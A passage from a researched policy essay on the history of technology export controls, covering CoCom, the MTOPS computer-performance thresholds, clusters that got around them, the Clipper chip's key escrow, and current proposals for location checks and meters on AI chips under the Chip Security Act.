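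Toshiba had earlier turned down Soviet requests for such machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment in violation of the rules. The French government defended the sale by arguing that the machines were only slightly above the limits, that détente had been in fashion and that CoCom "did not work very well".

A company's refusal to sell helps keep a machine out of a shipyard only while every other supplier refuses too. Once a competitor has sold one, refusing loses the company an order and protects very little. The legal exceptions of the 1970s had weakened the embargo in much the same way, because each sale one government approved made it harder for the others to turn down their own companies' requests.

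The United States responded with a 1988 trade law that barred foreign companies from the American market for two to five years if they were convicted of selling CoCom-controlled items without a license. Access to that market was worth far more to most large companies than a Soviet order. The National Academies thought that tougher penalties and better licensing had limited direct illegal sales by 1990, but diversion through countries outside CoCom continued.

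According to ChinaTalk, the submarine propeller case was the only evasion that provoked a strong American response, partly because Americans were worried about Japanese competition. The case came to light in 1987, the year the United States imposed tariffs on Japan over chips. If ChinaTalk is right, the trade dispute influenced which violation the United States punished.

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. The members share a control list but name no target country, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The United States continued to restrict computer exports with its own performance thresholds.

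### Denial, delay and cost

Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped delay progress. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. This is the most specific figure anyone has offered, but Mountain was assessing his own program and had served on Bucy's task force. Lind and Mastanduno are more skeptical and attribute the Soviet lag mainly to poor absorption of technology.

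Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry, who also led the 2024 paper on compute governance, wrote ChinaTalk's favorable assessment of CoCom. They point out that CoCom was already in place when transistors began to transform telecommunications, which reinforced the American head start, and that the Soviet Union never produced a computer company able to compete abroad. But they also call CoCom's results mixed and enforcement its greatest weakness. Their case relies heavily on the outcome of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union could have fallen behind even without the embargo.

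Some of this disagreement comes from using different standards. If the aim was denial, meaning the Soviet Union would never get the technology, CoCom failed for a great many items. It may have done better with others, since Soviet collectors left about two-thirds of the military commission's requests unfilled each year. But they kept trying to fill those requests, so some of the acquisitions were only delayed.

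Delay is a more realistic aim, and the evidence for it is stronger. But the size of the Soviet lag doesn't measure the embargo's effect, because Soviet factories would have taken years to copy a chip even if engineers could have bought the original freely. The embargo could delay their access to the original and to the machines for producing it. Free trade would have given Soviet users better computers sooner, but it might not have improved the country's computer industry. Hanson found that Western equipment had left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on further imports.

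The embargo could also succeed by making technology more expensive. The National Academies found evidence that controls slowed Soviet acquisition and raised its price. In 1980 the Soviet Union saved about 400 million rubles in research costs from a portion of the Western technology it obtained, less than the half billion it was setting aside each year to collect such technology. The comparison is rough because the savings figure excludes the rest of the technology and the value of getting weapons sooner, but it suggests that theft was not a cheap substitute for research.

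The controls also hurt Western countries, through lost sales and quarrels between allies. Some Pentagon officials argued that the controls more than made up for this by saving billions of dollars in defense spending. Members of the National Academies panel, including former defense officials, questioned those estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel was especially concerned about American rules that hindered trade with friendly countries. It put American exports in 1985 at $360 billion, with more than 60 percent going to other CoCom members and less than 1 percent to the Soviet bloc. A rule that cost American companies 2 percent of their sales to those allies would have lost them more than all their sales to the Soviet bloc were worth.

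## Performance thresholds for exported computers, 1990s to 2006

Designers of nuclear weapons and aircraft wanted fast computers, but so did weather forecasters and ordinary businesses. The US government therefore required an export license only for computers above a certain speed, which depended on the buyer's country. For countries such as China and Russia, officials raised the threshold 27-fold between 1996 and 2002. In 2006 they stopped using the unit in which they had measured it.

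### How officials rated a computer

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated the rating from a computer's design, without running any software on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that a rating for export control must be a single number that is easy to calculate, open to government audit and independent of software.

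The exporter began with the rate at which each arithmetic unit in the computer could complete operations, in millions per second. Because an operation on longer numbers does more work, the exporter adjusted this rate for word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers the unit handled:

performance of one unit = operation rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

The multiplier is 1 for a unit that works on 64-bit numbers and two-thirds for one that works on 32-bit numbers. When several units shared the same memory, the exporter counted the fastest in full and the others at three-quarters, roughly to allow for the time that units lose when they work together:

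composite theoretical performance = fastest unit + 0.75 × (sum of the other units)

Intel's 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon, a server chip on sale in 1999, had two units that could each complete two 32-bit operations per cycle. Each unit therefore did 1,100 million operations a second, which comes to 1,100 × 2/3 = 733 MTOPS. The second unit counted at three-quarters, so the chip's rating was 733 + (0.75 × 733) = 1,283 MTOPS. Each additional Xeon in the same computer added two more units at three-quarters, or 1,100 MTOPS. These results match the manufacturers' estimates of 2,383 MTOPS for two chips, 4,584 for four and 8,983 for eight, which GAO published in November 1999.

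The formula ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors, both of which affect how fast programs run. In December 1997 the Pentagon brought together officials, academics and industry representatives to check the measure. According to GAO's December 2000 audit, they found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, and they expected the errors to grow. A computer just below the license threshold could therefore outperform one well above it.

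### Four groups of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world into four "tiers". Officials considered each country's weapons programs, its own export controls and its relations with the United States, among other things. GAO's audit of September 1998 gives the limits:

| Tier | Countries | License required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe | No |
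| 2 | 106, including South Korea and Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, from 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

The split in tier 3 meant that an American company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a license, but not to a Chinese army laboratory. The company had to work out whether the buyer was civilian or military. This saved the government a lot of work, and the number of licenses it approved for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. But some officials and companies told GAO that exporters lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones, particularly in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the army.

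Two cases soon showed how the controls could fail. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a study for Congress, describes how Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the computers to a commercial center in the same town. In the other case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. Hong Kong was in tier 2 and China in tier 3, so the border between them was an obvious weak point. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

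Congress thought exporters were screening buyers poorly, so in November 1997 it returned part of that job to the government. A new law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 of these computers to tier 3 countries, nearly half of them to China. GAO estimated that only 141, or about 3.4 percent, had gone through licensing because of a possible military or weapons-related buyer.

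The law also required American officials to visit each of these computers after delivery. By January 2002, they still had more than 700 visits to make in China, where the government decided when visits could take place. A visit could confirm that a computer was still in the right place, but staff at the American weapons laboratories told GAO that the owner could easily hide what it was computing.

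### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The government first raised the tier 3 threshold in July 1999 and then did so four more times in two and a half years.

| Announced | Threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 level |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
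| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

In August 2000 the government also ended the separate limit for military buyers, so 28,000 MTOPS applied to both military and civilian buyers. The threshold's 27-fold rise over the six years from January 1996 equals about 4.8 doublings, or one every 15 months on average, although the threshold did not move for the first three and a half years.

The original figure of 7,000 MTOPS came largely from *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 study by Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. They called computers uncontrollable if tracking them would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. Small, cheap computers sold in large numbers through resellers were the hardest to track. They also thought a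 model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, because by then early buyers were replacing their machines and the manufacturer might not know where the old ones went.

This reasoning is sensible, but GAO found no data to support the figures. The study's estimates of how many machines would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to their main source, they could not control anything below 4,000.

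Later thresholds followed Intel's product plans. The July 1999 threshold of 12,300 MTOPS was just above the 12,251 MTOPS that Intel expected from a computer with eight of its next Xeon chips. In August 2000, the administration set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. By 2002, it based the threshold on a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS.

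Faster chips explain only part of this rise. An Itanium was rated at about 6,500 MTOPS, nearly four times as much as the Xeon chip behind the 1999 threshold. The rest of the rise came about because officials changed the reference machine from eight processors to 32. They could observe how fast a new chip was, but they had to judge how large an ordinary computer was, and choosing a larger one decontrolled more machines.

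Without some increase in the limit, the rule would have covered ordinary office computers. Most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so many would have needed a license for China under the 1996 limit. Motorola's G4 chip, used in Apple's Macs, already rated 2,469 MTOPS in 1999, above the limit for military buyers.

The Commerce Department defended the increases on the grounds that such computers were widely available, but most of them were American. In a companion report of September 1998, GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, and that American exporters could not name a sale they had lost to a foreign competitor in tier 3. Japan and Germany, the main alternative suppliers, had similar controls. So under the legal test of foreign availability, the controls could still work. The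 department called that test a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

### How clusters got around the threshold

A license requirement for whole computers works only if buyers cannot build an equivalent from parts that need no license. In 1999, American companies could sell processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a license. Seven of the Xeon chips described above had a combined rating of 1,283 + (6 × 1,100) = 7,883 MTOPS, which exceeded the 7,000-MTOPS threshold above which whole computers needed a license even for civilian buyers. When that threshold rose to 12,300 MTOPS that summer, exceeding it took twelve chips.

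Putting that many processors in one computer was not easy. Three of the largest sellers of eight-processor machines told GAO that customers who wanted to add a Pentium III chip had to have the seller modify it first. Clustering ordinary computers over a network avoided this difficulty. The linking equipment added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, and much of the software for dividing the work among them was free.

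The government's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. In February 2000 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed the figure, which was two and a half times the threshold the President set that August. GAO's December 2000 audit includes a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, on the American list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programs, was advertising computers made from clusters of workstations. The auditors concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

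The evidence for this is good, but the 70,000 figure overstates clusters' performance. The same audit warned that adding up the ratings of linked computers was inaccurate because the total left out the time they spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. Some problems could not be divided among computers at all, and Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers.

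Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that clusters were harder to run than to build. A busy center has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between computers, disks and archives. Manufacturers of large machines supplied software for this, but a center with a home-made cluster had to do much of it by hand. Officials at Livermore thought this would be less of a problem for China and India than for the United States, since both had plenty of skilled workers at low wages.

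Offices within the Defense Department disagreed about how much these difficulties mattered. Its science office believed that foreign users could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS and that the controls were therefore pointless. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought countries of concern still faced serious obstacles. An October 2001 department study supported the agency's view and warned against using clusters to justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer.

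MTOPS measured speed, whereas today's training-compute thresholds count total operations. A user with a slower machine could therefore often do the same calculation by waiting longer. Weapon designers can usually wait, and the State Department pointed out in 2002 that the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos were themselves replacing central mainframes with networks and clusters. But missile tracking requires immediate answers, so a license requirement on large single computers may still have helped to restrict that kind of work.

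### Missing evidence on military uses

The 1997 law required the President to justify each higher threshold in a report to Congress. The report had to cover the foreign supply of computers up to the new level, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. The information on military uses came mainly from the 1998 Stanford study by Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer, who listed the computers on which American users ran particular military programs.

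The study listed 172 military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO found only 22 of them in the President's report of August 2000. Of the 172, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range in which the President was lifting controls. The Pentagon office that wrote this part of the report covered three of the study's ten categories and said it lacked the resources to do its own review.

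Even with a complete list, officials would not have known where to set the threshold. Goodman and his colleagues had recorded the computer each American user had, which was often the fastest they could afford. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of the time, with a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. In 1999 the administration accepted that it could not find a performance level below which computers had no significant military use. Officials therefore set the threshold at the level of the fastest computers they thought they could no longer control, without judging that slower ones were harmless.

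Information about the buyers would have been more useful. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked American intelligence and defense agencies which countries could put fast computers to which military uses, and "received few answers". The Energy Department did examine nuclear weapons, and concluded in 1998 that a country building its first, simple bomb needed only personal computers. China had the most to gain from faster computers, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests, because it had data from earlier tests to use in its simulations. A follow-up study in April 2001 found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapon designers, but by then American companies could sell China computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS without a license.

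### Industry's forecasts and the 2002 audit

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a lobbying group for American computer companies, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for a higher threshold. Industry representatives told Pentagon officials that servers with 32 Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002. They described China as the important long-term market and warned that foreign competitors would take it if the limit stayed the same. The President's report to Congress that December repeated the forecast and named ten companies that would make such servers.

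GAO contacted all ten companies and found in its August 2002 audit that only one, Unisys, was making the machine. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans, because they saw little software or demand for anything so powerful. A market research firm's data showed no shipments of these servers in the first quarter of 2002. Unisys's director of government affairs was also one of the two chairmen of the coalition that had asked for the change, though that does not show that anyone made the forecast in bad faith.

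The Commerce Department's regulations provided for formal studies of foreign availability, but officials said they had not done one because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also told the auditors that the department lacked the resources. They had instead held meetings and looked at the companies' websites, which did not show that the ten companies were planning the server.

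This fits the idea that capture means deferring to whoever has the information. But Commerce did not defer to every industry. When makers of chipmaking equipment brought proof that foreign competitors were selling to restricted countries, the department rejected their claim.

In its reply to GAO, Commerce admitted that the market might not have grown as quickly as expected, but argued that the forecast was irrelevant. It said buyers would be able to get the same computing power from mass-produced Itanium chips and ordinary networking equipment, whether or not anyone sold the 32-processor server. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but said governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. President Clinton had taken a similar view in January 2001, when he supported ending the controls and kept them only because the law required it.

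Commerce also quoted GAO's own finding from 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective, which seemed to leave little reason to object to a higher threshold. GAO answered that clusters were still slower and more troublesome to use, and that countries of concern would avoid those drawbacks if they could buy the finished machine. The two positions are compatible, because a control can fail to deny a capability and still make it slower and more expensive to get, as the CoCom embargo probably did. But neither department had estimated how much these obstacles helped American security, so Congress could not compare that benefit with the benefit to exporters of a higher threshold.

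That benefit was probably small too. Few customers wanted computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and most who asked for them got them. In 2001 companies applied for only 16 licenses for such machines, and the government refused just one. Six of the approved licenses were for China. This also makes it hard to fully accept Lewis's argument that computer controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. The rules may have made Chinese buyers worry about future supply, but by 2001 they were blocking very few sales.

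The increase strained relations with other exporting countries. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, still had an agreed threshold of 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could now sell some machines without a license while some of their competitors still needed one. Partners complained that the United States had acted alone, although most of them wanted to remove computers from the shared list entirely, which the United States opposed.

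### Looking for a better measure

By 2000, almost everyone agreed that MTOPS was out of date, but not on what should replace it. GAO collected a dozen ideas from officials, laboratories and companies, and found that nobody had fully assessed any of them.

Counting processors was the simplest option. For example, a computer with eight or more might need a license for export to tier 3 countries, and officials would not need to revise the rule each time chips got faster. But experts could not agree on what counted as one processor, and a count does not measure how powerful each one is. Officials would also have needed to make exceptions for unusual designs.

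A benchmark, a standard program used to time computers, would measure actual performance. The Commerce Department's advisers looked at Linpack, an accepted industry test, but its results changed with the operating system, and exporters did not always know which system the customer would use. Some companies doubted that the industry would ever agree on a test and expected designers to find ways around whichever one the government chose.

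Other proposals would have adjusted the threshold automatically as the market changed. Under a plan from Sandia National Laboratories, the Commerce Department would check every six months which American processors had entered mass production and set the threshold at a multiple of one such processor's performance. If the multiple were eight, a 1,750 MTOPS chip would give a threshold of 14,000 MTOPS, and a 6,500 MTOPS chip would give 52,000. Companies could also free a new computer from export controls by first selling a set number, perhaps 100 or 500, in the United States. These rules would have relied on actual production and sales instead of forecasts like those that failed in 2002. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up. One official objected that controls would depend on the market rather than on national security.

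A related proposal would have required a license for any computer fast enough to make the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers that two universities update twice a year, or to make its top 100 or 250. Supporters liked that the list relied on a public test and that one or two new chips could not suddenly shift the threshold. The auditors recorded no objection specific to this proposal. But a ranking measures only relative speed, so it has the same weakness as the sales index. It would drop the license requirement for older machines as faster ones displaced them, even if the older machines remained useful for weapons. It also would not stop a buyer from linking slower machines together.

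Clustering also undermined most of the other ideas. The government could have rated a computer by the maximum number of processors it could hold, but buyers could link several computers after delivery. The government could have restricted networking equipment, but factories around the world made it. Officials also considered tagging exported computers and monitoring them remotely, which would have required the buyer's cooperation.

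McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a 2001 commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that no single number could adequately measure such systems and recommended dropping the controls. The Defense Science Board preferred to control military software. Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none because everyone knew how to apply it.

### Adjusted peak performance

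In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new formula, adjusted peak performance, which a committee of industry and government experts had developed for the Commerce Department. The Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously that year, and the United States put it into effect on April 24, 2006. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the old formula greatly overrated computers made from ordinary processors compared with true supercomputers. Calculating an MTOPS rating had also become so complicated that it sometimes required a manufacturer's secret design details, and experts could still disagree about the result.

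The new formula counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and are typical of specialized supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The weights reflect how much of its theoretical speed each type reaches on relevant programs. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or one trillion weighted operations per second.

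One of the bureau's examples is AMD's Opteron, an ordinary processor that ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completed two operations per cycle. That is 0.0052 trillion operations a second, which is multiplied by the weight of 0.3 to give 0.00156 weighted teraflops. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors rates about 1.6 weighted teraflops.

A laboratory could instead put the same 1,024 processors into 256 ordinary computers, four in each, and link them with Ethernet, the standard office network. The bureau would rate the whole cluster as if it were one of those computers, because it counts clusters in full only if they have proprietary high-speed networks. The rating would be 0.00624 weighted teraflops, or 1/256 of the Cray's. The Cray would do many jobs faster because of its special network, but not 256 times faster.

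The bureau had already treated ordinary networks this way under MTOPS, so the gap predated the new formula. The formula more accurately ranked machines that manufacturers built and sold as supercomputers, which were few enough for officials to track. Buyers could still assemble large clusters from computers that did not require an export license.

The formula also gave a zero rating to any processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it was with shorter ones. AI chips mostly compute with shorter numbers, and current US rules use a different measure for them, total processing performance (TPP).

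## The Clipper chip and controls built into hardware

Once an exported computer reached its buyer, American officials could check on it only by visiting. A government can also try to build its access into the hardware. The United States tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted telephone calls, and the government kept a spare key.

Using Clipper was voluntary. Officials promoted it by buying it for federal agencies and offering easier export terms than other strong encryption received. AT&T, the main company to build the chip into a product, sold between 10,000 and 20,000 devices, about 9,000 of them to the Justice Department.

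### How key escrow worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into a telephone and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published method that the government had approved. The FBI feared that cheap encryption devices would make wiretaps useless, and the government persuaded AT&T to use the Clipper chip instead. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, designed the chip and its encryption method, Skipjack. VLSI Technology manufactured the chips, and Mykotronx, a small California company, programmed them and sold them to equipment makers.

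During programming, each chip received a serial number and a secret key 80 binary digits long. The government kept a copy of this key in escrow, meaning that third parties held it until someone with the right to it asked. It split the copy between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury Department:

chip's key = first part XOR second part

XOR compares two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the first part were 1011 and the second 0110, the key would be 1101. An official who had only the first part would learn nothing about the key, because every possible second part gives a different key.

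At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new key for that conversation. Each chip then sent a short block of data along with the call. The block contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the conversation's key encrypted with the chip's own secret key. The chip also encrypted the whole block with a key that all Clipper chips shared.

Police with a court order could record the call and use the shared key to read the serial number. They would then ask both agencies for their parts of that chip's key, combine the parts and decrypt the conversation. The same key would decrypt every other call the device made, so users had to trust the police to stop when the court order expired. Critics also pointed out that both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch, like the FBI.

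### The government's case

Officials wanted Clipper to keep court-authorized wiretaps working, and it gave police no new legal power. American courts were authorizing 900 to 1,000 wiretaps a year, many of them in drug and organized crime cases. In return, the government offered users stronger encryption. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so an eavesdropper trying every key would face about 17 million (2^24) times as many. A business worried about foreign spies or competitors would have been safer with Clipper than with the device AT&T had first planned.

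The NSA kept Skipjack, the chip's encryption method, secret so that other manufacturers could not sell the same strong encryption without escrow. Five outside cryptographers examined Skipjack under secrecy rules in 1993 and found no significant weakness. After the NSA published it in 1998, researchers still found no practical way to break it.

Escrow had to be voluntary to be politically acceptable, but criminals could easily avoid a voluntary system. Officials hoped Clipper would become so common that criminals would use it out of convenience, as they used ordinary telephones despite knowing about wiretaps. That hope was reasonable only if millions of law-abiding customers bought Clipper first.

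### Why hardly anyone bought it

Customers had little reason to buy Clipper devices. An AT&T device cost about $1,200, and both people on a call needed one. Foreign buyers would have been paying for encryption whose keys the American government held, so easier export terms did little to help sellers. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans surveyed opposed the plan.

Alternatives were also easy to get. Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program for email, had been spreading over the internet since 1991, and companies outside the United States sold hundreds of encryption products. Because Skipjack was secret, programmers could not include it in ordinary software, where most encryption was heading. The secrecy also kept most outside experts from checking the design. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the escrow mechanism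 and still use the chip's encryption.

That July, Vice President Al Gore told a member of Congress that the administration would consider other approaches. Later versions of escrow also failed, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption.

Unlike VHDL, the Pentagon's chip-design language, Clipper met a need of the police rather than of its users. The Justice Department's 9,000 devices were far too few to create a market for the chip.

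### Tagging exported computers

In December 2000, when the performance thresholds for computers were failing, GAO described a different proposal, in which exporters would attach a monitoring device to a computer before shipping it. The device would collect data for the government and send it to a command center in the United States.

Officials from the Energy Department and three weapons laboratories, along with people in the computer industry, objected that the system needed the user's cooperation and that a user with unsupervised access could tamper with it without the government finding out. They also warned that privacy worries might put off honest foreign customers, and that collecting data from so many computers might take more resources than the government had. They added that even a working monitor could not show what the owner was using the computer for.

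These objections were opinions, not test results, and the manufacturers among the critics stood to lose sales. Still, the objections cover most of what people now dispute about AI chips.

### Checking a chip's location

The simplest function proposed for AI chips is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip answers, and the server times the round trip:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

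Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's answer within a millisecond of sending a request, the chip is no more than 100 kilometers away. If a company sold a chip to a data center in Kuala Lumpur and someone moved it to Beijing, about 4,300 kilometers away, its answer to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 43 milliseconds. The user can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

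Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Someone who extracted the secret code a chip uses to identify itself could also defeat the check by having another device respond from the permitted place.

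Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips and relies on signed reports from them. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date. Their customers' work stays private, though the US government can audit where the chips are. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on older chips such as the H100.

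### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Republican Bill Huizenga and seven cosponsors from both parties introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

The bill also offers exporters an incentive, as Clipper did. Its 2025 text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), suggested that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. But exporters could not opt out of the checks, whereas telephone makers were free to ignore Clipper.

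The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose the mechanism, with options ranging from a signal-based location check to an occasional audit of the data center. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits would have to be "periodic" but not random, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors came.

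Rehman also found that the committee had relaxed the bill's deadlines. The basic requirement was originally due in 180 days. Commerce now has two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to require them, though it no longer has to do so. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2030.

Industry has given inconsistent advice on whether the tracking requirements are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's cosponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing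 and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but the company announced its own tracking requirement less than three weeks later. Officials depended on the companies they were regulating for technical facts, as they had with the server forecasts of 2001.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Leaders in both houses had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

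### Which objections still apply

Limited resources are now much less of a concern. Owners keep AI chips together in large numbers, so officials would not have to visit machines one by one, as they did in the 1990s. If the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers sat in clusters of 20,000, inspectors could see them all in five visits, though smaller cloud companies will have spread theirs more widely. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, excluding companies' spending.

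Cost is also less of a problem for buyers of AI chips. Clipper added about $1,200 to the price of a telephone, but an AI chip already costs tens of thousands of dollars, and data centers already have the network connections that a location check needs.

Cooperation is also easier to get than it was for Clipper. A Clipper customer could choose another product, while most companies that want the best AI chips have to buy from Nvidia and need its software and support afterward. Smugglers still will not cooperate, but a chip that stops responding is a warning. The committee's bill would allow time for repairs, then require a report to Commerce if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. Officials could then question the original buyer, although the chip might be gone by then.

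The risk of losing customers has shrunk for the same reason, but it could return if buyers find good chips elsewhere. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A location check reveals much less than Clipper did, since it gives the government no access to the user's data, but buyers have to trust the seller about what else a chip can do.

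Tampering remains a serious problem, because the owner has the chip for years and may have a government's help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that designers should try to make tampering evident rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors do with seals. This approach is more realistic for AI chips than it was for scattered office computers, but it offers little protection in a country that refuses to let inspectors into its data centers.

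The objection about use still applies almost in full. A chip can stay where its license allows while a customer in another country rents it over the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95 percent accuracy, but they tested it in data centers where nobody was trying to fool it. Detecting training also doesn't show what the model is for.

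### Meters and off switches

Some proposals would have the chip count its own operations, which could show whether a developer had crossed a legal threshold for training compute. H100s already contain such counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. A more secure design would place 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each allowing only a licensed amount of computing. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

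Chips therefore have room for such meters, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years to get them into wide use. By that estimate, a program that started in 2027 would reach wide use between mid-2032 and 2035.

A chip that stops working when its license expires has an off switch, so it revives the argument over Clipper most directly. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, but Clipper's history supports part of it, since even the NSA approved a mechanism with a flaw that one outside researcher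 found.

A flaw in an off switch could let an attacker shut down other people's data centers, whereas the flaw in Clipper only let users escape wiretaps. A flaw in the circuits might be impossible to repair after the chips were installed. Some of the engineers proposing on-chip controls want to build them on open-source security designs so that outsiders can look for such flaws before the chips are made.

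## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Most of the controls proposed for building into AI chips don't exist yet. Since October 2022 the United States has relied on export licenses instead, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the rules repeatedly, partly because Nvidia and its customers adapted to each version and partly because presidents changed their minds about which sales to allow.

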